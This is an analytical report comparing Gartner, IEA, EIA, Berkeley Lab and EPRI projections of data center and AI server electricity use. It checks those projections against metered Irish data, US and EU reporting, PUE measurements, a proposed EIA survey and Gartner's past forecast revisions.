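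However, shipped servers use electricity only once they have a building and a power supply. Advanced packaging limits chip production, but the other bottlenecks the IEA identifies affect this later stage. Transformers and grid connections take years to obtain. Local opponents also blocked or delayed 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by the IEA.

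The conflict in the Middle East is a risk to chip production. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers need for cooling and cannot replace when making advanced chips. After strikes damaged Qatar's plants, chipmakers drew on their inventories and other suppliers.

According to Wang, Gartner also accounts for shortages, delays and the conflict. The two organizations seem to differ on how much these problems will slow growth, and neither has published a figure for the effect.

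### The money each forecast requires

Finance can also limit growth, because data centers for advanced AI cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computing equipment. The IEA estimates that its central projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030. Large technology companies and specialist AI cloud firms plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, most of it in data centers. That is 75% more than in 2025. Five years of investment at the 2026 level would total about $3.6 trillion, so annual spending would have to average only slightly more than that level to meet the IEA's estimate.

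Gartner forecasts that worldwide "power demand" will rise by 186 GW between 2025 and 2030, much more than the IEA's projection implies. If average draw stays at 48% of installed capacity, the IEA's 950 TWh requires about 226 GW, up 112 GW from 114 GW in 2025. At the same cost per gigawatt, Gartner's expansion would require about $6.5 trillion, or an average of $1.3 trillion a year. This estimate is rough because some of the money pays for replacing old equipment and Gartner may define capacity differently.

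Companies could spend that much only if investors kept funding them. The IEA notes that investment in 2026 will use almost all of the largest companies' operating cash flow, and that investors became more cautious in late 2025. Companies have already ordered much of the equipment that will run in 2027, so a loss of investor confidence would affect Gartner's figure for 2030 more than its crossover date.

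### Evidence to look for in 2027

Growth rates are a better test of the disagreement than the total for 2026, provided that the figures for both years come from the same organization. Gartner forecasts 565 TWh for 2026, and the IEA's projections imply 555 to 561 TWh if growth is steady, so an estimate of about 560 TWh would be consistent with both. The IEA published its reports on AI in April 2025 and April 2026. If it publishes another in April 2027, that report will probably include a first estimate for 2026.

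| Observation | Would favor the IEA | Would favor Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total data center electricity use in 2026 | about 15% | about 26% |
| Growth in AI's electricity use in 2026, including overhead | about 25% | about 80% |
| Growth in conventional servers' electricity use | 7–9% a year | 1–2% a year |
| AI servers switched on during 2027 | about 10 GW | 15 GW or more |

The last row assumes that servers draw 65% of their rated power. For the IEA, it also assumes a PUE of 1.2 and steady growth, which would add about 47 TWh at AI-focused facilities in 2027. That growth requires about 7 GW of additional AI servers. The 10 GW figure is higher because it also covers some replacement of older machines and servers in other facilities.

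Gartner could also be right about the growth of AI servers and the IEA about the growth of conventional ones. In that case, AI servers will still overtake conventional servers in electricity use in 2027, and total use will be higher than either organization projects for that year.

Chip deliveries and electricity use together can indicate what is limiting growth. If manufacturers keep delivering servers at the pace Epoch AI estimates and total electricity use grows by only 15%, many of the new servers are probably idle for lack of power or buildings. The IEA would then be right that bottlenecks are holding back growth, even if its shipment figures turned out too low. If deliveries slow, the more likely cause is a memory shortage or weaker demand.

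## United States projections by the EIA and research institutes

The United States has about half of the world's data center capacity, so American projections offer another test of Gartner's forecast. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's (Berkeley Lab) central projection grows about as fast as Gartner's world total, while the EIA's long-term cases seem to grow much more slowly. Scenarios from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) cover most of the gap between the two.

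### Servers in the EIA's long-term outlook

The EIA published its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* in April 2026, with projections to 2050. Its model treats servers as equipment in commercial buildings, alongside lighting, refrigeration and office computers. The model projects the floor space of 11 types of building in nine regions, then calculates the energy each use requires. A hospital's server room counts under health care, and a standalone data center counts under "other". The 2026 edition is the first to report servers separately from other commercial computing.

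The EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) says that the data on server numbers and power draw come from a December 2024 Berkeley Lab report. The EIA uses a 2018 survey of buildings to locate the servers. Its projections are therefore not independent of Berkeley Lab's.

The EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (May 2026) estimates that servers used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 22 to 33% in 2050, or 446 to 818 TWh. These figures cover only servers, because the EIA counts their cooling with that of other commercial buildings.

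The low end of the range is roughly the result of the Counterfactual Baseline case, which applies the laws in force in December 2025 and assumes gradual technological progress. The EIA used to call this the Reference case, but renamed it because readers often mistook it for the EIA's preferred or most likely case rather than a baseline for comparison with the other cases. The high end comes from the High Electricity Demand case, which changes the assumptions about data centers, according to the EIA's case descriptions.

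| | Counterfactual Baseline | High Electricity Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Servers installed in 2050 | 60 million | 113 million |
| AI servers' share of them | about 30% | over 60% |
| Growth in the number of AI servers | exponential to 2040, then linear | exponential to 2050 |
| Extra efficiency gains after 2040 | average power draw falls 10% every three years | none |
| Electricity used by servers in 2050 | 446 TWh | 818 TWh |

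The extra efficiency gains in the Counterfactual Baseline compound to about 30% by 2050. The High Electricity Demand case also needs 84 TWh more for cooling that year.

A table in the case descriptions gives servers' electricity use in 2050 as 800 and 1,440 TWh, about 1.8 times the published figures of 446 and 818 TWh, with no explanation. The published figures fit the EIA's other statements better. The same table shows server use growing 8.5-fold and 15.7-fold from 2018, which implies about 52 TWh in 2018 if the published figures are used. This is close to the 2020 level of about 51 TWh or less implied by the EIA's statement elsewhere that 818 TWh is more than 16 times 2020 use.

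### Comparing the EIA's figures with Gartner's

Gartner forecasts 1,200 TWh for 2030, and the EIA's highest figure for 2050 is 818 TWh. These numbers don't show that the EIA expects less growth, because they differ in scope and kind. Gartner predicts worldwide electricity use, including cooling, storage and networking. The EIA projects how much electricity servers in the United States would use under certain assumptions.

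Comparing the EIA's and Gartner's 2025 estimates for servers alone is fairer. American commercial customers bought 1,486 TWh of electricity that year, according to EIA data reported by Reuters (2026). The EIA's rounded 7% share for servers equals about 104 TWh, with a possible range of 97 to 111 TWh. Gartner's two server categories total 288 TWh worldwide, so the EIA-based US figure is 36% of Gartner's global figure. The US also accounts for 36% of Gartner's total for 2026, or 204 of 565 TWh.

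The EIA's estimate of 104 TWh covers only servers, so overhead, storage and networking must be added before it can be compared with the 204 TWh. If servers use about 60% of a data center's electricity, as the IEA estimates, the total is 173 TWh. Gartner's ratio of total use to server use, 1.55, gives 161 TWh.

The EIA's estimate also has to be projected to 2026 to compare it with Gartner's. The EIA releases year-by-year tables with the Outlook, but its written analysis concentrates on 2025 and 2050, so the figures here for the years between are interpolations. At a constant growth rate, server use would rise 6.0 to 8.6% a year to reach 446 to 818 TWh by 2050. If it instead rose by the same number of terawatt-hours each year, more of the growth would come early. These two paths give 110 to 133 TWh for servers in 2026, or about 170 to 220 TWh with everything else included. Gartner's 204 TWh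 falls within that range.

The same scenarios put electricity use in 2030 at 139 to 247 TWh for servers and about 215 to 410 TWh in total. Gartner has no public US figure for 2030, but 36% of 1,200 TWh would be about 430 TWh. The EIA and Gartner roughly agree about current use, but Gartner expects faster growth.

The EIA's long-run growth rates also look low compared with recent growth. By its own figures, servers' electricity use at least doubled between 2020 and 2025, growing by about 15% a year or more. The EIA built these cases to explore the period to 2050, so they are weak evidence against a forecast for 2030.

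### The EIA's short-term outlook

The EIA updates its forecast for 2026 and 2027 every month. The November edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that US electricity generation will rise from 4,425 TWh in 2025 to 4,539 TWh in 2026 (up 2.6%) and 4,595 TWh in 2027 (up 1.2%). It attributes the 2026 increase to commercial demand and a hot summer. The forecast has no separate line for data centers, but most of them are commercial customers, so growth in commercial demand gives a rough check on projections of data center use.

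Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports the EIA's October forecast that commercial consumption will grow by 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. That is about 55 TWh and 43 TWh. If the US share of Gartner's totals stays at 36%, American data centers will add 43 TWh in 2026 and about 50 TWh in 2027. This would account for most of the commercial growth that the EIA expects in 2026 and exceed it in 2027, when electricity use in shops, offices and other commercial buildings would have to fall.

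That is possible, since the EIA expects a milder summer in 2027, and data centers that generate their own electricity may not appear fully in the commercial figures. But the EIA's forecast is more consistent with slower growth in 2027 than with Gartner's 24%.

The short-term forecast has also changed a good deal within the year. Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) puts the July forecast for total US consumption in 2027 at 4,399 TWh, while the growth rates in the October edition imply about 4,356 TWh. Some of the drop probably comes from Texas. Semafor's *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (2026) reports that the EIA lowered its outlook for the state in response to the governor's August moratorium on data center construction. The revision of about 43 TWh is as large as the growth that Gartner's figures imply for all US data centers in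 2026.

### Berkeley Lab's count of equipment

Berkeley Lab, a US Department of Energy laboratory, publishes the most detailed public estimates of American data center electricity use. In its December 2024 report, the lab estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 (Teneo, *Data Center Flexibility*, 2026).

The successor, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), came out in June. It starts from shipments of servers and AI chips, using data from Omdia, S&P Global and IDC. Like the IEA, it works from the bottom up to a total for whole facilities, which excludes cryptocurrency mining.

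The new estimate for 2024 is 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity use. This is at the low end of the earlier projection for that year, mainly because suppliers shipped fewer GPUs in 2023 and 2024 than earlier data showed, and because the researchers revised their assumptions about the power AI servers draw during inference. The new central projection is 464 TWh for 2028, which is near the middle of the old range, and 649 TWh for 2030.

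Smith and colleagues changed their main assumptions one at a time to see how much each affects the 2030 result.

| Change from the central projection | US data centers in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 | |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 | −11% |
| 15% more custom AI chips installed | 664 | +2% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
| Inference servers draw more power when idle and are busier | 782 | +20% |
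| All assumptions at their lowest | 521 | −20% |
| All assumptions at their highest | 843 | +30% |

The power that inference servers draw affects the projection most. In the central projection, an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, and inference servers reach only 20% utilization in 2030. If power rises linearly with utilization from idle to rated power, as in the IEA's method, an inference server averages 36% of its rated power. Raising both assumptions to 30% brings the average to 51%.

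The Brookhaven server's idle draw of 18% supports the central assumption, but H100 chips drew 43% or more while running inference, which supports the higher one. Berkeley Lab's central projection could easily be too low on this point.

The test with fewer chips also gives a rough estimate of AI's share. Installing 15% fewer AI chips reduces electricity use by 71 TWh. If use falls in proportion to the number of chips, AI accounts for about 473 of the 649 TWh in 2030, or 73%, including overhead. Gartner's figures imply about 75% worldwide that year if AI servers are assigned a proportional share of infrastructure electricity. The IEA expects AI-focused facilities to use 49%, though it counts AI servers in other facilities as conventional use.

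Berkeley Lab's central projection grows by 22.5% a year from 2024 to 2030, which is closer to the 20.8% for Gartner's world total than to the roughly 15% for the IEA's April projection. If American data centers used 649 TWh in 2030, the IEA's 950 TWh would leave only about 300 TWh for the rest of the world, and Gartner's 1,200 TWh would leave about 550 TWh.

This supports Gartner's forecast less than it appears to. The IEA also relies on Omdia's shipment data, but it assumes that financial and physical limits will slow the expansion. Smith and colleagues leave out changes in supply chains, regulation and the availability of grid power because they would have to speculate about them. They project how much electricity the expected equipment would use if operators could install and power it.

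The central projection may imply too much growth in 2026 and 2027. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 192 TWh in 2024 to 464 TWh in 2028 would add about 59 TWh in 2026 and 74 TWh in 2027. Both increases are larger than the growth the EIA forecasts for the whole commercial sector, and the 2027 increase is also larger than the roughly 69 TWh of growth it forecasts for all US electricity consumption.

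### EPRI's count of construction projects

EPRI, a nonprofit research organization that works closely with electric utilities, based its 2026 scenarios on data center buildings instead of chips. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) combines state-level data on data centers that are operating, under construction or announced, and projects that data centers will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030.

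The scenarios differ in how many projects companies complete by then, as EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) explains:

- **Low (9%):** most projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning.
- **Medium (13%):** all projects under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning.
- **High (17%):** all projects under construction or in advanced planning, and 30% of those in early planning.

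EPRI projects that US data center electricity use will rise from 177–192 TWh in 2024 to 380–790 TWh in 2030, and its medium scenario works out to roughly 575 TWh. It estimates that AI currently accounts for 15 to 25% of data center electricity. If AI reaches the 73% that Berkeley Lab's figures imply for 2030, it will overtake all other computing in American data centers before then, though neither organization gives a year.

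Electricity use is hard to predict from announced projects. In *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, Marshall (2026) quotes EPRI's Thomas Wilson: "There's a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed." Marshall also cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may open late or never.

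Completed data centers do not use all their capacity. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues at EPRI, gives 35 to 44 GW of nominal capacity for computing equipment in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. If the low estimates are paired with each other and the high estimates with each other, average draw, including cooling, was 50 to 58% of that capacity in 2024 and is 68 to 77% in the 2030 scenarios. EPRI evidently expects data centers to run much closer to capacity than they do now. If average draw were 58% of capacity in 2030, data centers would use about 285 to 670 TWh that year.

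EPRI has sharply raised its projections since May 2024, when it expected data centers to use 4.6 to 9.1% of US electricity in 2030. The new range starts about where the old one ended. EPRI attributes the change mainly to a surge in projects announced or under construction in the previous 18 months.

### The projections side by side

| | Scope | Base year | 2030 value (TWh) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
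| EIA, 2026 | Servers in US commercial buildings, without overhead | 104 TWh in 2025 | about 140–250, interpolated | Number of servers and power per server, in long-run cases to 2050 |
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | US data centers, without cryptocurrency mining | 176 TWh in 2023 | none (325–580 in 2028) | Equipment shipments and power per device |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | US data centers, without cryptocurrency mining | 192 TWh in 2024 | 649 (521–843) | Equipment shipments and power per device |
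| EPRI, February 2026 | US data centers, with cryptocurrency mining | 177–192 TWh in 2024 | 380–790 | Capacity operating, under construction and planned |
| Gartner, June 2026 | US part of the world total | 204 TWh in 2026 (forecast) | about 430, if the US share stays at 36% | Not published, probably server sales |

Gartner's US figure is low compared with those of the two research institutes. Gartner projects that US data centers will use 204 TWh in 2026, only 6% more than Berkeley Lab's estimate of 192 TWh for 2024, although Gartner's world total grows by 46% over the same two years. If US use had also grown by 46% from Berkeley Lab's estimate, it would be about 280 TWh in 2026, or half of Gartner's world total, which is in line with the country's share of installed capacity.

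Gartner may be assigning too little of its total to the United States, or it may be leaving out some of the sites that Berkeley Lab counts. If it is leaving out sites, its world total for 2026 is probably too low as well. The EIA's lower estimate for 2025 fits Gartner's figure better, but the EIA's model relies on Berkeley Lab's older data, so the newer equipment count deserves more weight.

### Why the ranges are so wide

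Differences in yearly growth compound over six years. From EPRI's 2024 level, growth of about 13% a year leads to 380 TWh in 2030, and about 27% leads to 790 TWh. The growth rate is uncertain because it depends on how many projects companies finish, how quickly they fill the buildings and how heavily they use the servers.

The ranges also mean different things. Smith and colleagues get their extremes by setting every assumption to its highest or lowest value at once, a combination they consider unlikely. EPRI varies only the share of projects that companies complete, and the EIA explores alternative futures. None of these ranges is a statistical confidence interval, so readers can infer little about how likely 649 TWh is from its being inside EPRI's range.

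Percentages are also hard to compare, because they depend on a forecast of all other electricity use. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is 11.8% of US electricity in 2030 under a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which expects electricity use outside data centers to grow by 24% in six years. EPRI's figures imply a smaller total, of which 649 TWh would be 14 or 15%. As a result, Berkeley Lab's central projection is about 75 TWh higher than EPRI's medium scenario, even though its percentage is lower (11.8% against 13%).

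More efficient hardware is unlikely to bring electricity use below these ranges soon. Wilson told Marshall that a much more efficient server would have little effect on demand through 2028 unless manufacturers expanded its production very rapidly. A shortage of power or a fall in AI investment could reduce use sooner, and Berkeley Lab's range does not account for either.

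## Metered and reported consumption

Electricity meters record how much electricity data centers use, without assumptions about chips, average draw or cooling. But a meter at the grid connection measures a whole site, so it cannot separate AI-optimized servers from conventional ones. The few published figures are most useful for checking how fast total use is growing in particular places. Operators also report PUE, which can be used to check the overhead in Gartner's forecast.

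### Ireland's meters

Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes the metered electricity consumption of the country's data centers for every quarter since 2015. In July 2026 it reported that they used 7,663 GWh in 2025, or about 7.7 TWh. That was 23% of all metered electricity in Ireland, compared with 18% for urban households.

| | Data center use (GWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of Ireland's metered electricity |
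|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Growth in Irish data centers' electricity use had slowed to about 10% a year by 2024, and the quarterly figures show no sign of it picking up again. In the last quarter of 2025, the data centers used 8.8% more than in the same quarter of 2024. Gartner estimates that worldwide use grew by 15.5% in 2025, and the IEA estimates 17%, both faster than the growth in Ireland.

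The 10% growth in Irish data centers' electricity use is weak evidence against Gartner's forecast, because Ireland accounts for only 1.7% of Gartner's world total. If Irish use grows by 10% again in 2026, use in the rest of the world has to grow by 26.7% instead of 26.4% for the forecast to be right. Growth in a small country also depends heavily on local planning rules and on when a few large sites open.

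The Irish figures might be better evidence about conventional servers if anyone knew what the data centers were running. Gartner estimates that conventional servers' electricity use rose by only 0.9% worldwide in 2025, while the IEA's model has it growing by about 9% a year. Ireland's 10% growth fits the IEA's rate much better if its data centers mostly do conventional computing, but it fits both if new AI servers caused most of the increase.

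The CSO's source data do not classify data centers separately, so it identifies them by searching for the names of known operators, consulting industry reports and the internet, and checking the largest customers' lines of business. This should find nearly all the big sites but will miss many server rooms in offices and hospitals, so the true share is probably somewhat above 23%.

### Large sites in the United States

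The United States has no such record because surveys of its utilities usually have no category for data centers. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) reports that a Harvard-led team published a study in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 that estimates how much electricity individual hyperscale sites use.

The researchers collected the locations and building footprints of 403 hyperscale data centers, as many as they could verify. From the sites' power capacity, they estimated yearly electricity use at about 82 TWh. EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026) gives the period as 12 months starting in May 2024. That is an average draw of 9.4 GW, or 23 MW per site. The total is a model estimate rather than a meter reading, and it depends on how much of their capacity the sites really use.

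Berkeley Lab estimates that all American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, more than twice the Harvard-led estimate. The Harvard-led study leaves out enterprise sites, smaller colocation sites and any hyperscale site that the researchers could not verify. Altiorem, a library of sustainable finance research, summarizes another American study of 2,816 operating data centers, in which 432 hyperscale sites use 40% of the electricity. Applying 40% to Berkeley Lab's total gives 77 TWh, close to the Harvard-led estimate.

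Electricity sales in Virginia provide a check on the study. The 142 Virginia sites in the study used the equivalent of 15.5% of the electricity sold in the state in 2024. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The two percentages cover different areas and years, but the sites missing from the study probably account for much of the gap.

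In Oregon, the study's sites used the equivalent of 18.6% of electricity sales. The consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia estimate that all the state's data centers used about 23% of its electricity in 2025, up from 3% in 2015. They associate data centers with 96% of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025. In Ireland, data centers accounted for 78% of growth over the same five years, according to the CSO.

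These shares matter a lot to local utilities, but they are of little use in assessing Gartner's forecast. The Harvard-led study covers only 12 months, so it gives no growth rate, and companies have concentrated data centers in Oregon and Virginia, so those states' shares are not typical.

### Compulsory reporting in the European Union

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of larger data centers to report their electricity use, water use and other data every year. The European Commission collects the reports in a database and publishes aggregated results. If every operator complied, Europe would have a yearly total based on records from each site.

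Most operators did not comply in the first round, which covered 2023. Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* puts participation at around 36%, and the foundation knows of no penalty for failing to report. International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* counts about 770 reporting sites out of more than 2,000 that should have reported. No operator in Czechia reported, and only about one in six did in Ireland. The CSO could still publish a total for Ireland because it uses electricity meter data, which it can get without operators' cooperation.

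Many of the operators that took part had incomplete or inaccurate data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. The next round, covering 2024, was no better in some respects. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes how disputes over confidentiality compromised it. The Netherlands published its national data first and more openly than any other member state, which exposed continuing problems with quality. (The Uptime Institute is a company that certifies data centers and does research on them.)

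Low participation makes growth even harder to measure than the total. If 36% of sites reported one year and 45% the next, reported electricity use would rise by about 25% even if no site used more. Gartner forecasts almost the same growth for the world in 2026. Analysts could use the EU database to test such a forecast only by comparing the same sites in both years, which the public aggregates do not allow.

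### What company totals can show

Many large operators publish environmental data for their whole fleet of data centers. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* compiles figures from the reports, news releases and blog posts of the 20 largest operators. Thirteen of these operators publish both PUE and water use per unit of electricity. Google's 2026 sustainability report also includes the electricity its data centers used.

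Fleet totals from Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be based on utility bills and the companies' own meters, so they should be accurate for the sites they include. Their growth is a poor guide to worldwide growth, because cloud companies take over work from other businesses' server rooms. For example, a bank might close a server room that used 100 GWh a year and move the work to a cloud company that needs 60 GWh for it. The cloud company's total would rise by 60 GWh even though worldwide use fell by 40 GWh. Similarly, a company that moves from leased buildings into its own may report more electricity without using more.

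The hyperscalers are responsible for much of the expansion, so their electricity use should be growing faster than the world total. Growth of 26% in their use in 2026 would therefore not confirm Gartner's forecast, while growth well below 26% would be stronger evidence against it. The companies will not publish their 2026 figures until 2027. Ireland's 2025 figures came out in July 2026, so its 2026 figures will probably come out around July 2027.

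De Vries-Gao found that company totals also do not show how much electricity AI uses. A sustainability report with one figure for all data centers combines the electricity used for AI training, web search and file storage. The companies could presumably estimate AI's share from their own server records.

### Measured overhead

Gartner forecasts that data centers will use 1.53 times as much electricity in total as their AI and conventional servers combined, in both 2026 and 2027. Comparing this ratio with measured power usage effectiveness (PUE) can show whether the forecast leaves a realistic amount for cooling and power conversion.

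| Source | What the average covers | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute, 2026 survey | Sites reported by operators worldwide | 1.52 |
| Spencer and Singh (IEA) | Estimate for all data centers in 2025, weighted by electricity | 1.38 |
| eu-LISA | EU average | 1.36 |
| Uptime Institute, 2026 | New, large sites with the best equipment | 1.3 or lower |

The survey average comes from Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). That average is falling slowly because many older sites remain in use, even though operators are rapidly building efficient ones. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and justice databases, gives the European average in a factsheet.

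A survey's average PUE can differ a lot from the combined PUE of all the data centers it covers. Suppose nine older sites each have 5 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.6, and one new site has 100 MW and a PUE of 1.2. The simple average is 1.56, but total electricity divided by computing electricity is 1.32. The survey also has a bias toward lower PUEs. Uptime Institute's *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (2025) explains that each operator reports on its largest data center, which leaves out smaller and usually less efficient ones.

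Gartner's ratio of 1.53 compares total electricity use with that of servers alone, so it is not directly comparable to the survey's PUE of 1.52. Gartner's figures imply a PUE below 1.53, because PUE also counts storage and networking as computing equipment.

| Share of total electricity used by storage and networking | Implied PUE, 2025 | Implied PUE, 2026 | Implied PUE, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
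| 5% | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 8% | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.33 |

If storage and networking account for 8 to 10% of consumption, in line with the IEA's estimate, Gartner's figures imply a PUE between 1.32 and 1.38, close to the European and IEA averages. Storage and networking can therefore explain most of the difference between Gartner's ratio and measured PUE, if Gartner counts them as infrastructure.

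This explanation works less well for the growth in 2027. Most new capacity is in large, recently built sites, so the PUE of each year's additions should be lower than the average for all sites. Gartner expects data centers to add 118 TWh in 2026, of which servers account for 82 TWh. If the additions have a PUE of 1.3, computing equipment uses 91 TWh. That leaves 9 TWh for storage and networking, a plausible share at about 7% of the additions.

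Gartner forecasts that data centers will use 137 TWh more electricity in 2027, with servers accounting for 88 TWh of the increase. At a PUE of 1.3, storage and networking would account for 17 TWh, or 13% of the increase. At a PUE of 1.2, they would account for 26 TWh, or 19%. That 19% is nearly twice the highest share the IEA gives, although AI clusters do need a lot of networking equipment. Gartner may have assumed that new sites will be less efficient than the best current ones, or applied the same overhead ratio to old and new servers.

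European reports partly support the cautious view of efficiency. The Green Web Foundation notes that average PUE differs by about 40% between the smallest and largest size groups, a smaller gap than large operators had suggested. Moving computing to bigger sites may therefore save less overhead than those operators claim, although the 64% of sites that did not report could be less efficient than those that did.

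The possible error is small. If the capacity added in 2027 had a PUE of 1.2 and used 10% of its electricity for storage and networking, data centers would add 120 TWh that year instead of 137 TWh. The 2027 total would be 685 TWh, about 2% below Gartner's forecast.

### The proposed American survey

The EIA is preparing to collect consumption data directly from American operators. In March 2026, the EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies, using web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site.

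In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA (2026) said its pilot surveys covered yearly electricity consumption, onsite generation, cooling, PUE, "server metrics", and the data center's type, age and floor area. No operator would have to answer every question. The agency planned another set of pilots in at least three more states and expected to finish both sets by the end of September. It described the pilots as preparation for a compulsory national survey and said their results would not be official statistics, though it could use them in research reports.

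The EIA proposed that national survey on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would go to every data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about nine hours, and would publish only aggregated results. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots as of late November, so it is unclear how many companies answered or whether they could supply the data.

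商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the official definition of a data center. It covers separate buildings and clearly marked areas within buildings, along with their cooling and backup power, and includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. The definition would resolve some of the uncertainty about what Gartner's forecast counts. Server rooms below 1 MW would still be left out, and most of those probably contain conventional servers.

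The notice does not list the survey's questions or say whether operators must answer them. If the survey is voluntary, it could miss many sites, as the EU's reporting scheme did when only about a third of sites reported despite a legal duty to do so. Operators could challenge a compulsory survey in court. Laila Kearney of Reuters writes that the EIA halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency mines after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive.

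Congress may also require a separate count. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, and that the act requires the EIA to add data centers and other computing sites to Form 861, its yearly survey of utilities. Utilities bill from meter readings, so this could produce an American series like Ireland's. The series would not distinguish between types of server, because utilities cannot tell what equipment their customers are running.

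Comments on Form EIA-872 close on January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House budget office. The EIA plans to run the survey in 2027, asking about 2026. It has not said when it will publish the results, but late 2027 or 2028 seems likely. Analysts could then compare the reported use with Gartner's figure of 204 TWh for American data centers in 2026. To measure growth, they would need a second survey covering 2027.

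The survey could show the crossover only if the form asked for AI servers' electricity separately. According to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*, the senators who pressed the EIA for a survey also asked it to separate AI servers from other workloads, but the agency's letter does not mention such a split. If the form asked only about the type of data center, the results could be used to compare AI-focused facilities with others, as in the IEA's figures, but not AI servers with conventional ones. Colocation operators might be unable to answer a more detailed question, because they often know how much power a tenant draws but not what kinds of servers the tenant has installed.

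Even a complete answer would cover only the United States, where AI servers probably overtake conventional ones earlier than they do worldwide. According to press reports, Gartner forecasts that AI will use 68 TWh in the United States in 2026, a figure that probably covers servers alone. If cooling and other infrastructure takes the same share of data center electricity there as worldwide, conventional servers would use about 66 TWh. A survey of 2026 consumption could therefore find the two kinds of server almost equal in the United States even though, by Gartner's figures, conventional servers still used more worldwide.

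## How earlier forecasts fared

The official consumption figures needed to check Gartner's forecast for 2027 will probably not appear before 2028. Until then, earlier forecasts give some idea of how far off this one might be. Forecasts of computers' electricity use have been both too high and too low, with much larger errors at long range than at short range.

### Gartner's revisions

Gartner published three sets of figures between November 2024 and June 2026. The table gives them in terawatt-hours.

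| Date of forecast | AI servers, 2025 | AI servers, 2027 | AI servers, 2030 | All data centers, 2025 | All data centers, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 335 | 500 | not published | not published | not published |
| November 2025 | 93 | not published | 432 | 448 | 980 |
| June 2026 | 95 | 258 | nearly 600 | 447 | over 1,200 |

The 335 TWh figure comes from ITPro's *Power supply shortages are a ticking time bomb for data center operators*, which gives yearly values for the 2024 forecast. The last AI figure for 2030 is based on a Tom's Hardware report that AI servers will use close to half of the total.

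Gartner's forecast of the electricity AI servers will use in 2027 fell by 48% between November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast of total use in 2030 rose by at least 22% between November 2025 and June 2026. AI servers account for about 70% of that rise, which Gartner did not explain.

Gartner's June figure for 2027 is lower than an older forecast but higher than its November 2025 forecast implied. In November, Gartner expected AI servers' electricity use to grow from 93 TWh in 2025 to 432 TWh in 2030. That implies 172 TWh in 2027 if use grows by a constant percentage each year, or 229 TWh if it grows by a constant amount. The June figure of 258 TWh is 13 to 50% higher. If conventional servers use about 200 TWh in 2027, the November forecast put the crossover in 2028 under constant percentage growth, or in 2027 under equal yearly additions.

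Gartner's estimates for 2025 hardly changed between its last two forecasts. This consistency does not show that the estimates are accurate, because they do not come from metered data.

### What the 2024 figure counted

The 500 TWh figure first appeared in August 2024. In *Emerging Tech*, a report for Gartner's clients, Cao, Priestley and colleagues (2024) described it as the power required for "infrastructure to run the incremental AI servers". Gartner repeated the figure in November 2024 and again in April 2025, in *Solving AI's Power Problem with Nuclear Energy* (2025). The chart in Intelligent Data Centres' *Gartner predicts power shortages will restrict 40% of AI data centres* (2024) has a similar label referring to "newly added AI servers per year".

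Gartner almost certainly did not mean each yearly value to cover only the servers added that year, although that is the literal reading. The values are 195 TWh for 2023, 260 TWh for 2024, 335 TWh for 2025, 401 TWh for 2026 and 500 TWh for 2027. If each year's new servers kept running, those installed over the five years would use about 1,690 TWh in 2027, more than twice what Gartner now expects for all data centers.

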